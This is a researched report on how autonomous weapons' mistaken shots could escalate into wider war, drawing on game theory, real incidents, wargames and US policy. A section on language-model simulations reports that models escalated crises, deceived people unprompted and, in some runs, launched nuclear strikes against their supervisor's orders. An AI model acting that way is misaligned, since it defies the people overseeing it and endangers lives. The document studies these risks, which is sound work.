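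A single exchange can include accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. Suppose an automatic battery on a border shoots down a neighbour's patrol aircraft by accident. The neighbour bombs the battery, expecting that to settle the matter, but the first state sees an attack on its territory and mobilises. The neighbour then decides to invade before the mobilisation is complete. HCSS argues that escalation easily reinforces itself however it starts, because once a crisis is under way, each side also wants to avoid losing it.

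### From one shot to the next

A mistaken shot leads to retaliation only if the victim notices it, attributes it to someone, believes it was intended, and responds before an explanation arrives. Any of these steps can fail. If a drone vanishes over the sea, the victim may think it crashed. If several countries have missiles in the air, the victim may not know whose missile hit. Its leaders may suspect an accident, or they may still be deciding what to do when the other side calls to explain.

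Let q be the probability that a shot draws another shot in reply. The first shot is certain, the second has probability q, the third q², and so on, so the average number of shots is

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q).

That is 2 shots if q is 0.5, and 10 if q is 0.9. In the table below, the invented probabilities for each step multiply to give q. In one column people decide whether to reply, and in the other both sides have software that fires back at once:

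| | People decide | Software fires back |
|---|---|---|
| Victim notices the shot and attributes it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Victim treats it as intended | 0.8 | 1 |
| Victim replies before an explanation arrives | 0.7 | 1 |
| Probability of a reply (q) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average number of shots | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of more than ten shots | 0.1% | 35% |

Human delay lowers q in the second and third rows, because it gives people time to doubt that the shot was intended and the other side time to explain. The delay helps little if nobody uses it to investigate. People can also raise q, since a government that has just lost soldiers may want to hit back even after hearing the explanation.

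With the figures in the table, the average falls from 10 shots to about three if even one side leaves the decision to people, because every second reply then depends on someone who might hold back.

The sum assumes that q stays the same throughout and that each shot draws at most one reply. If a shot can set off several weapons and draws 1.2 replies on average, the expected number of shots grows by 20% each round, and only a shortage of ammunition or an order to stop limits it. The model also doesn't account for replies that are larger than the attack they answer.

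### The fear of being struck first

A mistaken shot may also convince the victim that a bigger attack is coming and that it should strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could compound until two sides that preferred peace went to war. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

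In the version of the argument in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) sets this out as a game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking an unprepared enemy is worth h, being caught unprepared is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. There is a known probability P that the other side will attack even though it shouldn't, because it is irrational or makes a mistake. Attacking is then worth (1 − P)h on average, and waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph. Attacking is better when

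P > 1 − h.

If h is 0.5, the limit is 0.5. When P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so a rational side waits. When P is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so it attacks.

Schelling found that fear between rational players does not build up gradually. If P is below the limit for both sides, each can see that the other has no reason to strike first, and worrying about the other's worries adds nothing. If P is above the limit for even one side, that side attacks, and the other, knowing it will, attacks too.

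A mistaken shot could push a crisis over the limit by raising the victim's estimate of P, and new weapons could lower the limit itself. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that swarms of cheap autonomous drones, which can attack from many directions at once, would strongly reward whoever struck first. If that raised h from 0.5 to 0.8, the limit would fall to 0.2, and a 30% chance of attack that both sides had tolerated would become a reason to strike.

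The gradual spiral occurs when people shoot out of nervousness instead of calculation. The householder's fear makes him more likely to shoot, and the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened and more likely to shoot in turn. Designers could unintentionally build the same pattern into a weapon. If both sides' batteries lower their firing thresholds whenever enemy batteries become more active, each side's alert will raise the other's.

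Schelling was writing about surprise attack between nuclear powers, where the first blow might cripple the enemy. After a clash between two patrol boats, striking first usually gains a side much less. If h is only 0.1, a rational side should wait unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 90%.

### Replies faster than leaders

Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms facing each other at close range in a crisis. Their software has a split second to react to any sign of attack, and a swarm that reacts too late may be destroyed. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could therefore start an exchange of fire. Scharre, writing about competing systems in general, points out that rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms, so neither side could test for this in advance.

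Two programs can produce an absurd result together even if each works as designed. Altmann and Sauer cite an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011. One seller's software kept its price just below a second seller's, while the second seller's software kept its price about 27% above the first's, so both prices rose with every round until a person noticed.

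Scharre thinks much of the danger of an autonomous system comes from the time between a failure and its correction. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, people quickly regained control of the batteries, which he thinks prevented many more losses. But if an enemy's weapons return fire within seconds, switching off the faulty battery does not end the incident. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* calls the worst case a "flash war", by analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

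On that day, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the first official report, a program took about 20 minutes to make a very large sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed. Scharre notes that researchers have disputed this account and that US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But he finds broad agreement that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

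The same report by the two US market regulators describes how a five-second trading halt helped. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the affected contract on the Chicago exchange where the big sale took place. Prices there steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, though many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at wildly wrong prices. Regulators then introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a single share if its price moves too fast. Smaller crashes still happen, and Scharre reports over 1,000 such halts on one day in August 2015.

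An exchange can do this because every trade passes through its computers and every trader has accepted its rules. In war, as Scharre puts it, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'", and no authority can undo a missile strike. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it takes hours or days to agree on a text and cannot switch off either side's weapons. A state can build a pause into its own weapons, but it may lose the battle if the enemy's weapons keep firing.

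The comparison is better evidence that fast programs can interact badly than that a flash war is likely. Most autonomous weapons in service shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, and destroying a missile in flight does not usually trigger automatic return fire. For a chain of automatic replies, both sides would need weapons that attack the other's launchers, ships or drones without waiting for an order. Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism would not operate if only one side had such weapons.

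Speed may also affect leaders' decisions before any machine has fired. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the concern that a government might expect to lose a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It could then plan to launch them on warning, before incoming missiles land, or authorize local commanders to use them. Either policy would make a mistaken shot much more dangerous. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which he wrote with Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, says that automation bias could also increase the risk of unintended escalation.

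The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts that Horowitz cites, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Historians still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

### Malfunction or attack?

When a state loses an aircraft, the state that fired holds the best evidence about whether the shot was a mistake, such as the weapon's settings, its software logs and the orders to its crew. The state that fired will probably say it was an accident, but a state that had fired on purpose might say the same to avoid retaliation.

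Suppose the victim thinks the attack had a 20% chance of being deliberate. If every state, guilty or innocent, would blame a malfunction, the explanation leaves that chance at 20%. If every innocent state but only half of guilty ones would do so, the chance falls to about 11%. An offer to hand over the logs and shut down every weapon of the same type would be more convincing, because a state planning further attacks could rarely make it without disrupting its plans. If every innocent state but only one guilty state in ten would make the offer, the chance falls to about 2%.

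Scharre raises a similar problem about the false alarm of 1983. Soviet officers could have called Washington to ask whether it had launched missiles, but they would have learned little from a denial, because the United States would also have denied a real attack.

An autonomous weapon can make it harder for the victim to judge whether a mistaken shot was deliberate. When a human crew fires, the victim can ask what a reasonable person would have believed in the crew's position. If a machine makes an error that no person would make, such as attacking a clearly marked hospital ship, the attack may look deliberate because no innocent explanation comes to mind. However, the victim may also find it easier to believe that a machine malfunctioned than that a trained officer made a mistake.

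An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, uses Iran Air Flight 655 to show how a victim can take a mistake for a deliberate attack. After the USS Vincennes shot down the airliner in 1988, Iranian leaders said the attack was deliberate and called on Iranians to fight the United States. The article wrongly blames the ship's automated system for the error, but the Iranian reaction is relevant whatever caused it. But Iran did not start a wider war, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq. Iran was exhausted and much weaker than the United States, so its leaders had strong reasons not to retaliate.

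### Fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders may take more risks with uncrewed weapons because none of their own soldiers will die if a mission goes wrong. The Forge calls this a moral hazard, which means taking greater risks because someone else bears the consequences. Altmann and Sauer make a similar argument about democracies, where the prospect of casualties often restrains governments. On this view, uncrewed weapons lead to more encounters in which a mistaken shot can happen.

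The best case for the argument is an incident on 10 February 2018, in which each reply was bigger than the last. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had flown into its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles brought down a crewed Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel then attacked Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. According to The Forge, the exchange stopped after Russia intervened.

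According to the article, Iran would have been highly unlikely to send a crewed aircraft. That is plausible, but the inference rests on Israel's strong air defences rather than on any record of what Iranian commanders discussed. The case shows how an exchange can grow, but it doesn't show how an error starts one, because none of these shots was a mistake.

In the article's second example, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019. President Trump ordered air strikes, then cancelled them less than an hour before they were due, partly because he thought they would be disproportionate. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile units instead. Iran may have been more willing to shoot because the aircraft had no pilot, but that also made it easier for Trump to call off the strikes. Whether uncrewed weapons make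 escalation more likely depends on which effect is larger, and researchers have tested this with wargames and surveys.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Tension between states can cause a mistaken shot as well as follow from one. On 3 January 2020, a US drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. Early on 8 January, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence crews expected the United States to hit back. Iran left its airspace open to airliners, and a few hours later Flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv. Within minutes, a Revolutionary Guards crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

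Iran's Civil Aviation Organization published its final report in March 2021. It said the crew had moved their missile system without realigning it properly, which left its bearings wrong by 105 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The crew reported the target, but the message did not reach their command centre, and they fired without permission. Canada and Ukraine found the report inadequate.

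Because the crew feared an American attack, they would have thought the target more likely to be hostile and waiting more dangerous, and both are reasons to fire. Unlike the machine in the earlier examples, the crew could have waited, and their orders apparently required them to.

Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting the mistake, but in May 2021 a judge in Ontario ruled that the missile attack had been intentional. A month later, a Canadian government team reported that it had found no evidence of premeditation, though it held Iran's senior officials responsible for the conditions that led to the attack.

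The shootdown did not widen the conflict. The dead were mostly Iranians and Canadians, and Canada was not exchanging fire with Iran. Canada, Ukraine and other affected countries pursued the case through diplomacy and international law. Meanwhile, the United States decided not to answer the missile strikes on its bases, which had killed no Americans. Washington would have faced much more pressure to retaliate if the crew had hit an American aircraft that morning, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when a mistaken shot hits the adversary.

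### Why a mistake may go no further

Leaders often have time to decide how to respond to a tactical incident. A pilot has seconds to react to a missile, but a government that has lost a pilot can wait until the next day. In 2019, Trump had time to order a response, reconsider it and choose another. Altmann and Sauer note that even during the Cold War's nuclear false alarms, missile flight times of 10 to 30 minutes gave people time to check whether the alarms were real.

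Horowitz adds that leaders generally want to control escalation and keep their options open. Armed forces are wary of handing critical decisions to software they cannot fully test. Faster detection could even give leaders more time to think, because warnings would arrive earlier. He considers the arguments on both sides logical and says no empirical evidence yet settles how AI will affect nuclear stability.

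His point about control is more reassuring for nuclear forces than for ships or border batteries. Presidents have strong reasons to keep nuclear decisions for themselves, but they routinely let junior commanders defend their own units. A weapon that automatically returns fire in self-defence might not need approval from anyone senior enough to worry about a wider war.

A machine's error may also give both governments an excuse to stand down. The state that fired can blame the weapon without admitting hostile intent or disgracing an officer, and the victim can accept this without looking weak. Defense One makes the related point that operators could sometimes justifiably say they did not intend an autonomous weapon's action, though it was discussing who should take the blame. If the victim's leaders would rather avoid a war, they don't have to believe the explanation completely, as long as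 their public finds it acceptable.

On 9 March 2022, India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, but nobody died. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. India later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures, so a malfunction was at most part of the cause. But the first explanation had stood long enough for the danger of escalation between the two nuclear-armed countries to pass.

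Blaming a software error for a mistaken shot would be less useful in the middle of a battle or after many deaths, and less convincing each time a state did it. A state that blames its software but leaves the same weapons switched on will find it hard to call the next shot an accident. It also has to explain the error before the victim retaliates, which it cannot do if the victim has set its own weapons to fire back automatically.

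## What do wargames and experiments show about escalation?

Governments have hardly ever had to respond to a mistaken shot by an autonomous weapon, so most research on the subject uses wargames, in which people play leaders or commanders in an invented crisis. Some games test how players react to an enemy's machines or to losing their own. In others, language models make the leaders' decisions instead. Very few games involve a machine that fires by mistake.

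### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes one wargame set in a future East Asia. China was the strongest power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the question was whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

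An article published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the game move by move. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still put crews in its ships and submarines, while the United States and Japan mostly let people decide and relied more on uncrewed forces.

The crisis began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but the attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic, and China only watched the exercise.

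China next followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. When the United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot some down.

Nobody had died when the United States and Japan decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which caused casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

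Wong says her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Instead, the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, misunderstanding seems to have caused more of it than speed did. None of the moves described there shows machines exchanging fire too fast for people to step in. A blockade planned by an AI confused the Americans, and China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. The first attack that killed anyone came from the side that had kept people in charge. The account also includes no mistaken engagement, since each side apparently hit what it meant to hit.

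RAND also concluded that escalation is less likely when people decide and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and losing machines hurts less than losing lives. Both advantages disappear when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. But leaving decisions to people had a drawback in the game, where the United States and Japan spent most of their time reacting while China chose when to escalate. To avoid that, a government might automate more of its decisions in the next crisis, even if it knew that this made escalation more likely.

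Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. An enemy cannot see a software setting from outside, so it has to rely on what the other side says about it. China did not react to the automatic missile defences, which suggests that the signal had little effect in that case.

One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely that chain is. Even if only 5% of such games would end in escalation, the one that was played could be among them. No AI of this kind was running a navy in 2020, so somebody had to invent the machines' behaviour, and the strange blockade may reflect what people expected an AI to do.

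To measure what the machines contributed, researchers would have to play the same crisis many times and change one thing. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that used this approach, randomly varying what players knew about a rival's AI. Even repeated games may be unsuitable if designed for another purpose. Heath's *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023) warns against using games that simulate combat to study deterrence or the control of escalation, because military and political questions require different information. RAND, however, built its game to study deterrence.

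### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who worked on the US drone programme while in the Air Force, has repeatedly run a wargame of the same crisis. An enemy shoots down an American military aircraft, and national security practitioners plan a response. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) explains that he randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew and kept everything else the same. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks adds that the groups played at the same time, so a change in the news could not explain a difference between them.

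No team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report on a talk given there.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of teams. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference and half the teams would have struck back anyway. With two teams in each condition, random assignment would still produce the same perfect split one time in six. With four in each, the chance falls to one in 70. Lin-Greenberg also ran survey experiments with military officers, which supported the result. A survey can include many more people than a wargame, but respondents answer alone, without having to argue their case to colleagues.

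He proposes two reasons for the milder response. The first is that governments retaliate to deter further attacks and usually try to match the harm they have suffered, so the loss of a drone calls for little retaliation. The second is that deaths make people angry, and angry people want revenge and accept more risk to get it. A government can also keep the loss of a drone quiet more easily, since no pilot has died or been captured.

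The price of an aircraft seems to matter much less than whether it has a crew. The US Navy drone that Iran shot down in 2019 cost $130 million, far more than many crewed aircraft, but President Trump pointed out that nobody had been aboard and said a crew "would have made a big, big difference".

Lin-Greenberg's best historical example is Russia's response to losing two aircraft to Turkey in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is unusually close because the same two governments were involved both times. But the jet was the second aircraft lost in a month, and Russia might have reacted more strongly the second time even if Turkey had shot down another drone.

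These findings suggest that one kind of accidental war is less likely, because governments seem less inclined to hit back after losing a drone. But uncrewed weapons still pose a moral hazard. Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts both points in his book *The Remote Revolution*, which argues that drones make confrontations more frequent but less likely to escalate. He told MIT News that leaders are willing to use force in more situations, but that "these confrontations are not necessarily escalating".

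The total risk depends on how many aircraft are lost and how likely each loss is to cause escalation. Suppose states lose 100 crewed aircraft and each loss has a 10% chance of leading to wider fighting, which gives ten escalations on average. If they sent drones instead and lost 500, they would average five escalations if the chance per loss were 1%, but 15 if it were 3%. The wargames provide good evidence that the chance per loss is lower for drones, but they cannot show how many more aircraft states will lose.

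They also centre on one shootdown, and restraint may weaken after repeated attacks. In RAND's game, the United States and Japan tolerated the sinking of an uncrewed ship, but after China also attacked their uncrewed aircraft, the allies sank a submarine. An enemy that expects no punishment for destroying drones has a reason to keep destroying them until the other side retaliates.

Commanders may still send crews into a crisis. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that when Lin-Greenberg's players could send either a B-2 bomber or a similar aircraft without a crew, some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams wanted both. RAND found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. If commanders put people in danger to show that they are serious, those people will be within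 range of any weapon that fires by mistake.

It is also unclear whether officers elsewhere would react the same way. Military Times asks how Chinese or Russian officers would respond to losing a drone or a crewed aircraft, and domestic politics might matter as much as the type of aircraft.

The larger gap is that Lin-Greenberg tested how teams respond when a machine is attacked, not when an autonomous weapon mistakenly fires on people, such as a bomber crew or airline passengers. He varied the aircraft that was lost, and the closest match is the crewed aircraft, because people were attacked. Every team retaliated after that loss. But his players were responding to a hostile act, and they might have held back if they had believed it was an error.

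### When the mistake is a machine's

According to a profile by Ken Shulman for MIT, Lin-Greenberg also found that national security experts are more likely to retaliate when their troops die because of an error in a rival's use of AI than because of an error by a human analyst. Lin-Greenberg accepts that this may sound counterintuitive, but suspects the experts were angry that the rival had "delegated a life-or-death decision to a machine".

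This finding weakens the hope that both governments could blame a faulty machine and stand down, because the victim may fully believe the explanation and still want to punish whoever put the machine in charge. The profile gives neither the size of the difference nor the number of people in the study, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not how much it matters. The finding also concerns errors in analysis. Letting a weapon fire on its own delegates even more to the machine and might cause more anger, but the study didn't test that.

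Anger could cancel out the benefit of a more believable excuse. Suppose a victim retaliates after 80% of attacks it thinks were deliberate, 20% of those it attributes to human error and 40% of those it attributes to a machine. If it believes claims of human error half the time, it retaliates in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%, of cases. If it believes claims of a malfunction 80% of the time, it retaliates in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%, or 48%. In this invented example, blaming the machine instead of human error reduces retaliation by only two percentage points, even though the victim believes that excuse much more often.

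Shulman also reports Lin-Greenberg's finding that experts were less likely to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence. A government might therefore hesitate to act on its own AI's warning but be quick to punish a rival for trusting an AI.

A wargame by Stanford University researchers comes closest to this situation. It put 214 national security experts into teams that advised an American president during a confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. A player brief from the Hoover Institution (2023), a research institute at Stanford, describes what is probably the same crisis. In the brief, an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters Taiwan's air defence zone in April 2026, and a month later the United States promises the island new missiles and artillery.

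American forces in the game had a new weapon that could fire automatically or only help with targeting. The teams first recommended how to use it and whether to fire on Chinese vessels. They then learned that the president had chosen fully automatic fire and that the weapon had misfired, causing Chinese casualties. After hearing how China had responded, they recommended a strategy, with options ranging from preserving the status quo to invasion. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training with it and China's response.

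In this game, an autonomous weapon harms people by mistake, and the players belong to the side that fired. The game can show whether a government backs down or becomes more aggressive after its own weapon makes a mistake. The researchers chose China's response in advance, so the game doesn't test whether the victim's government would retaliate.

Researchers could tell several hundred officers that a foreign battery has shot down one of their country's transport aircraft. A random half would read that the crew misread the screen, and the other half that the battery fired automatically. Some officers in each half would also read that the foreign government had switched off every battery of that type. The officers' choices would show whether a machine's error makes people angrier than a human error does, and whether switching off the weapons calms them down.

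### Language models in charge of a state

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the software behind chatbots. Each model is given a written description of a crisis and generates its country's next move. A weapon's classifier only labels what its sensors detect. The simulations are therefore relevant if a government asks a language model how to respond after a missile battery has fired, but they don't measure how often the battery would mistake an airliner for a bomber.

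In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests of whether language models escalate conflicts, using five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, while another model described the consequences of their actions. The countries could negotiate trade deals, send messages, carry out cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. The researchers tested every model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

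All five models escalated early on by a statistically significant amount. Fujimoto and Benz, who summarise the results, note that some jumps were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but they appeared with most of the models.

As in weapon trials, the absence of a rare outcome in a few runs is weak evidence that it won't happen. A model that used nuclear weapons in 5% of games would have about a 60% chance of never using them in ten games.

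The Stanford researchers also had language models play their Taiwan Strait game and compared them with the human experts. The models' choices were fairly similar to the experts' overall, but they differed significantly on individual actions and were more aggressive in some conditions. The results depended on which model was used and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion between the team's members. Those discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although one would expect real teams of these two kinds to give very different advice.

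The models were therefore sensitive to changes that should hardly matter but not to one that should, which makes them poor substitutes for people in research on escalation. It also suggests that an official who asked a model for advice in a crisis might get a different answer by asking differently.

The problem persists in newer models. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. In these simulations, models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. Ignoring an order is more worrying than giving aggressive advice, but only if the model is connected to a weapon.

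For *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one for use on the battlefield) in about 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

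Payne ran 21 games, enough that his main result is unlikely to be a fluke. If nuclear use occurred in 20 of them, the true rate for these models in this simulation is probably above 75%. But more runs of the same simulation would not show whether the models would behave the same way in a different one. Even within his study, the rules mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end, but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A person might also take a last chance to win before a deadline, particularly in a game with no real casualties.

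Language models do not always seem more aggressive than people. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compares a US National Security Council run by AI with one run by people in another simulated conflict over Taiwan. The team playing China moved more aggressively against the AI council, partly because it seemed to want to avoid confrontation. The human council decided not to use force to defend the islands of Kinmen and Matsu, which it thought indefensible. But it also sent ships to escort other vessels through China's blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war.

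The AI's caution may therefore have encouraged the other side to escalate. This is weak evidence about how China would behave, because Americans played the Chinese team, and the institute warns that they may have assumed Chinese leaders think as they do. Still, the case shows why counting a model's own aggressive actions is not enough, since a model could take few of them and still give advice that makes an opponent bolder.

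The cause of the escalation in these simulations is still unknown. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long, bitter border dispute. They answer "We Don't Know" in the title and call for research to find the cause.

The models may have picked up the tendency to escalate from books and news reports, which give far more space to wars than to crises that ended peacefully. If so, the tendency would appear in many different games. It could also come from the games themselves. A model given a long list of military actions and a story about bitter rivals may choose violence because the setup resembles a story that ends in war. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the crisis the same and changing one feature at a time, such as the number of violent options, the deadline or the history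 of the dispute. They could also add a mistaken shot to half of the games, to see whether the model playing the victim treats it as a possible accident.

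## Which rules and safeguards are meant to prevent mistaken shots?

Nobody can say how often a mistaken shot would lead to wider fighting, so it makes sense to try to prevent such shots. Armed forces do this with rules on how to design, test and use weapons. Diplomats have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade but have not yet agreed on any that bind states.

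### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch objects that neither this version nor the 2012 one makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also points out that the new version replaces "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". The US government argued in 2018 that the wording has to be flexible because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations.

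The directive is more specific about testing. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. When engineers change the software, they must check that critical safety features still work. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and the force must have a way to notice when conditions change. These rules are meant to catch models that fail in unfamiliar conditions, though trials can't cover everything that happens in a war. The directive puts the Pentagon's research chief in charge of work on minimum standards of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate.

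A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match what the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. A loitering munition without a radio link can't get that input, so it has to stop.

Displays must show operators which actions they need to take and which the weapon will take by itself. Such a display might have helped in 2003, when the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" apparently did not expect one to fire.

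Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

The review exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though Patriots misidentified two crewed aircraft as missiles in 2003 and fired at them. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and trained operators.

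The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, quoted in Breaking Defense. Horowitz ran the aircraft-identification experiments with Kahn and was a Pentagon official in 2023.

### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV reports that a new chapter on the future of targeting includes a line about "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon also wrote in the doctrine that the speed of war and its rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

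This is a prediction, not permission to use such systems. The doctrine tells forces to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them.

The guidelines could have come from an update to Directive 3000.09. On 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue one and told it to review the directive every year. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the update to respect the chain of command and fit the administration's AI policy, but gives little idea of what the update should include about human judgement. The AI policy includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" as well as making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines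 controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a supervised autonomous weapon could qualify without anyone approving individual shots.

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. No revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the American rules. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which may contain some of the new policy.

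The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June, which would put the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require weapons to have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The targeting records could help a government show that a shot was a mistake, and the near-miss reports would supply some of the missing statistics on how often crews and machines almost fire at the wrong target.

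The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not a general limit on these weapons. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A committee draft is not binding until both chambers agree on a bill and it becomes law.

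Some evidence also suggests that Pentagon teams do not always follow existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the ten included tools as well as weapons.

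Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memo and are not formal instructions. But Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, much of which is unfinished. UA.News' *GAO*, relaying a Defense News article, reports that 29 of 64 actions were incomplete in April 2026. The unit overseeing this work had filled three of its ten positions.

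### Delay as a risk

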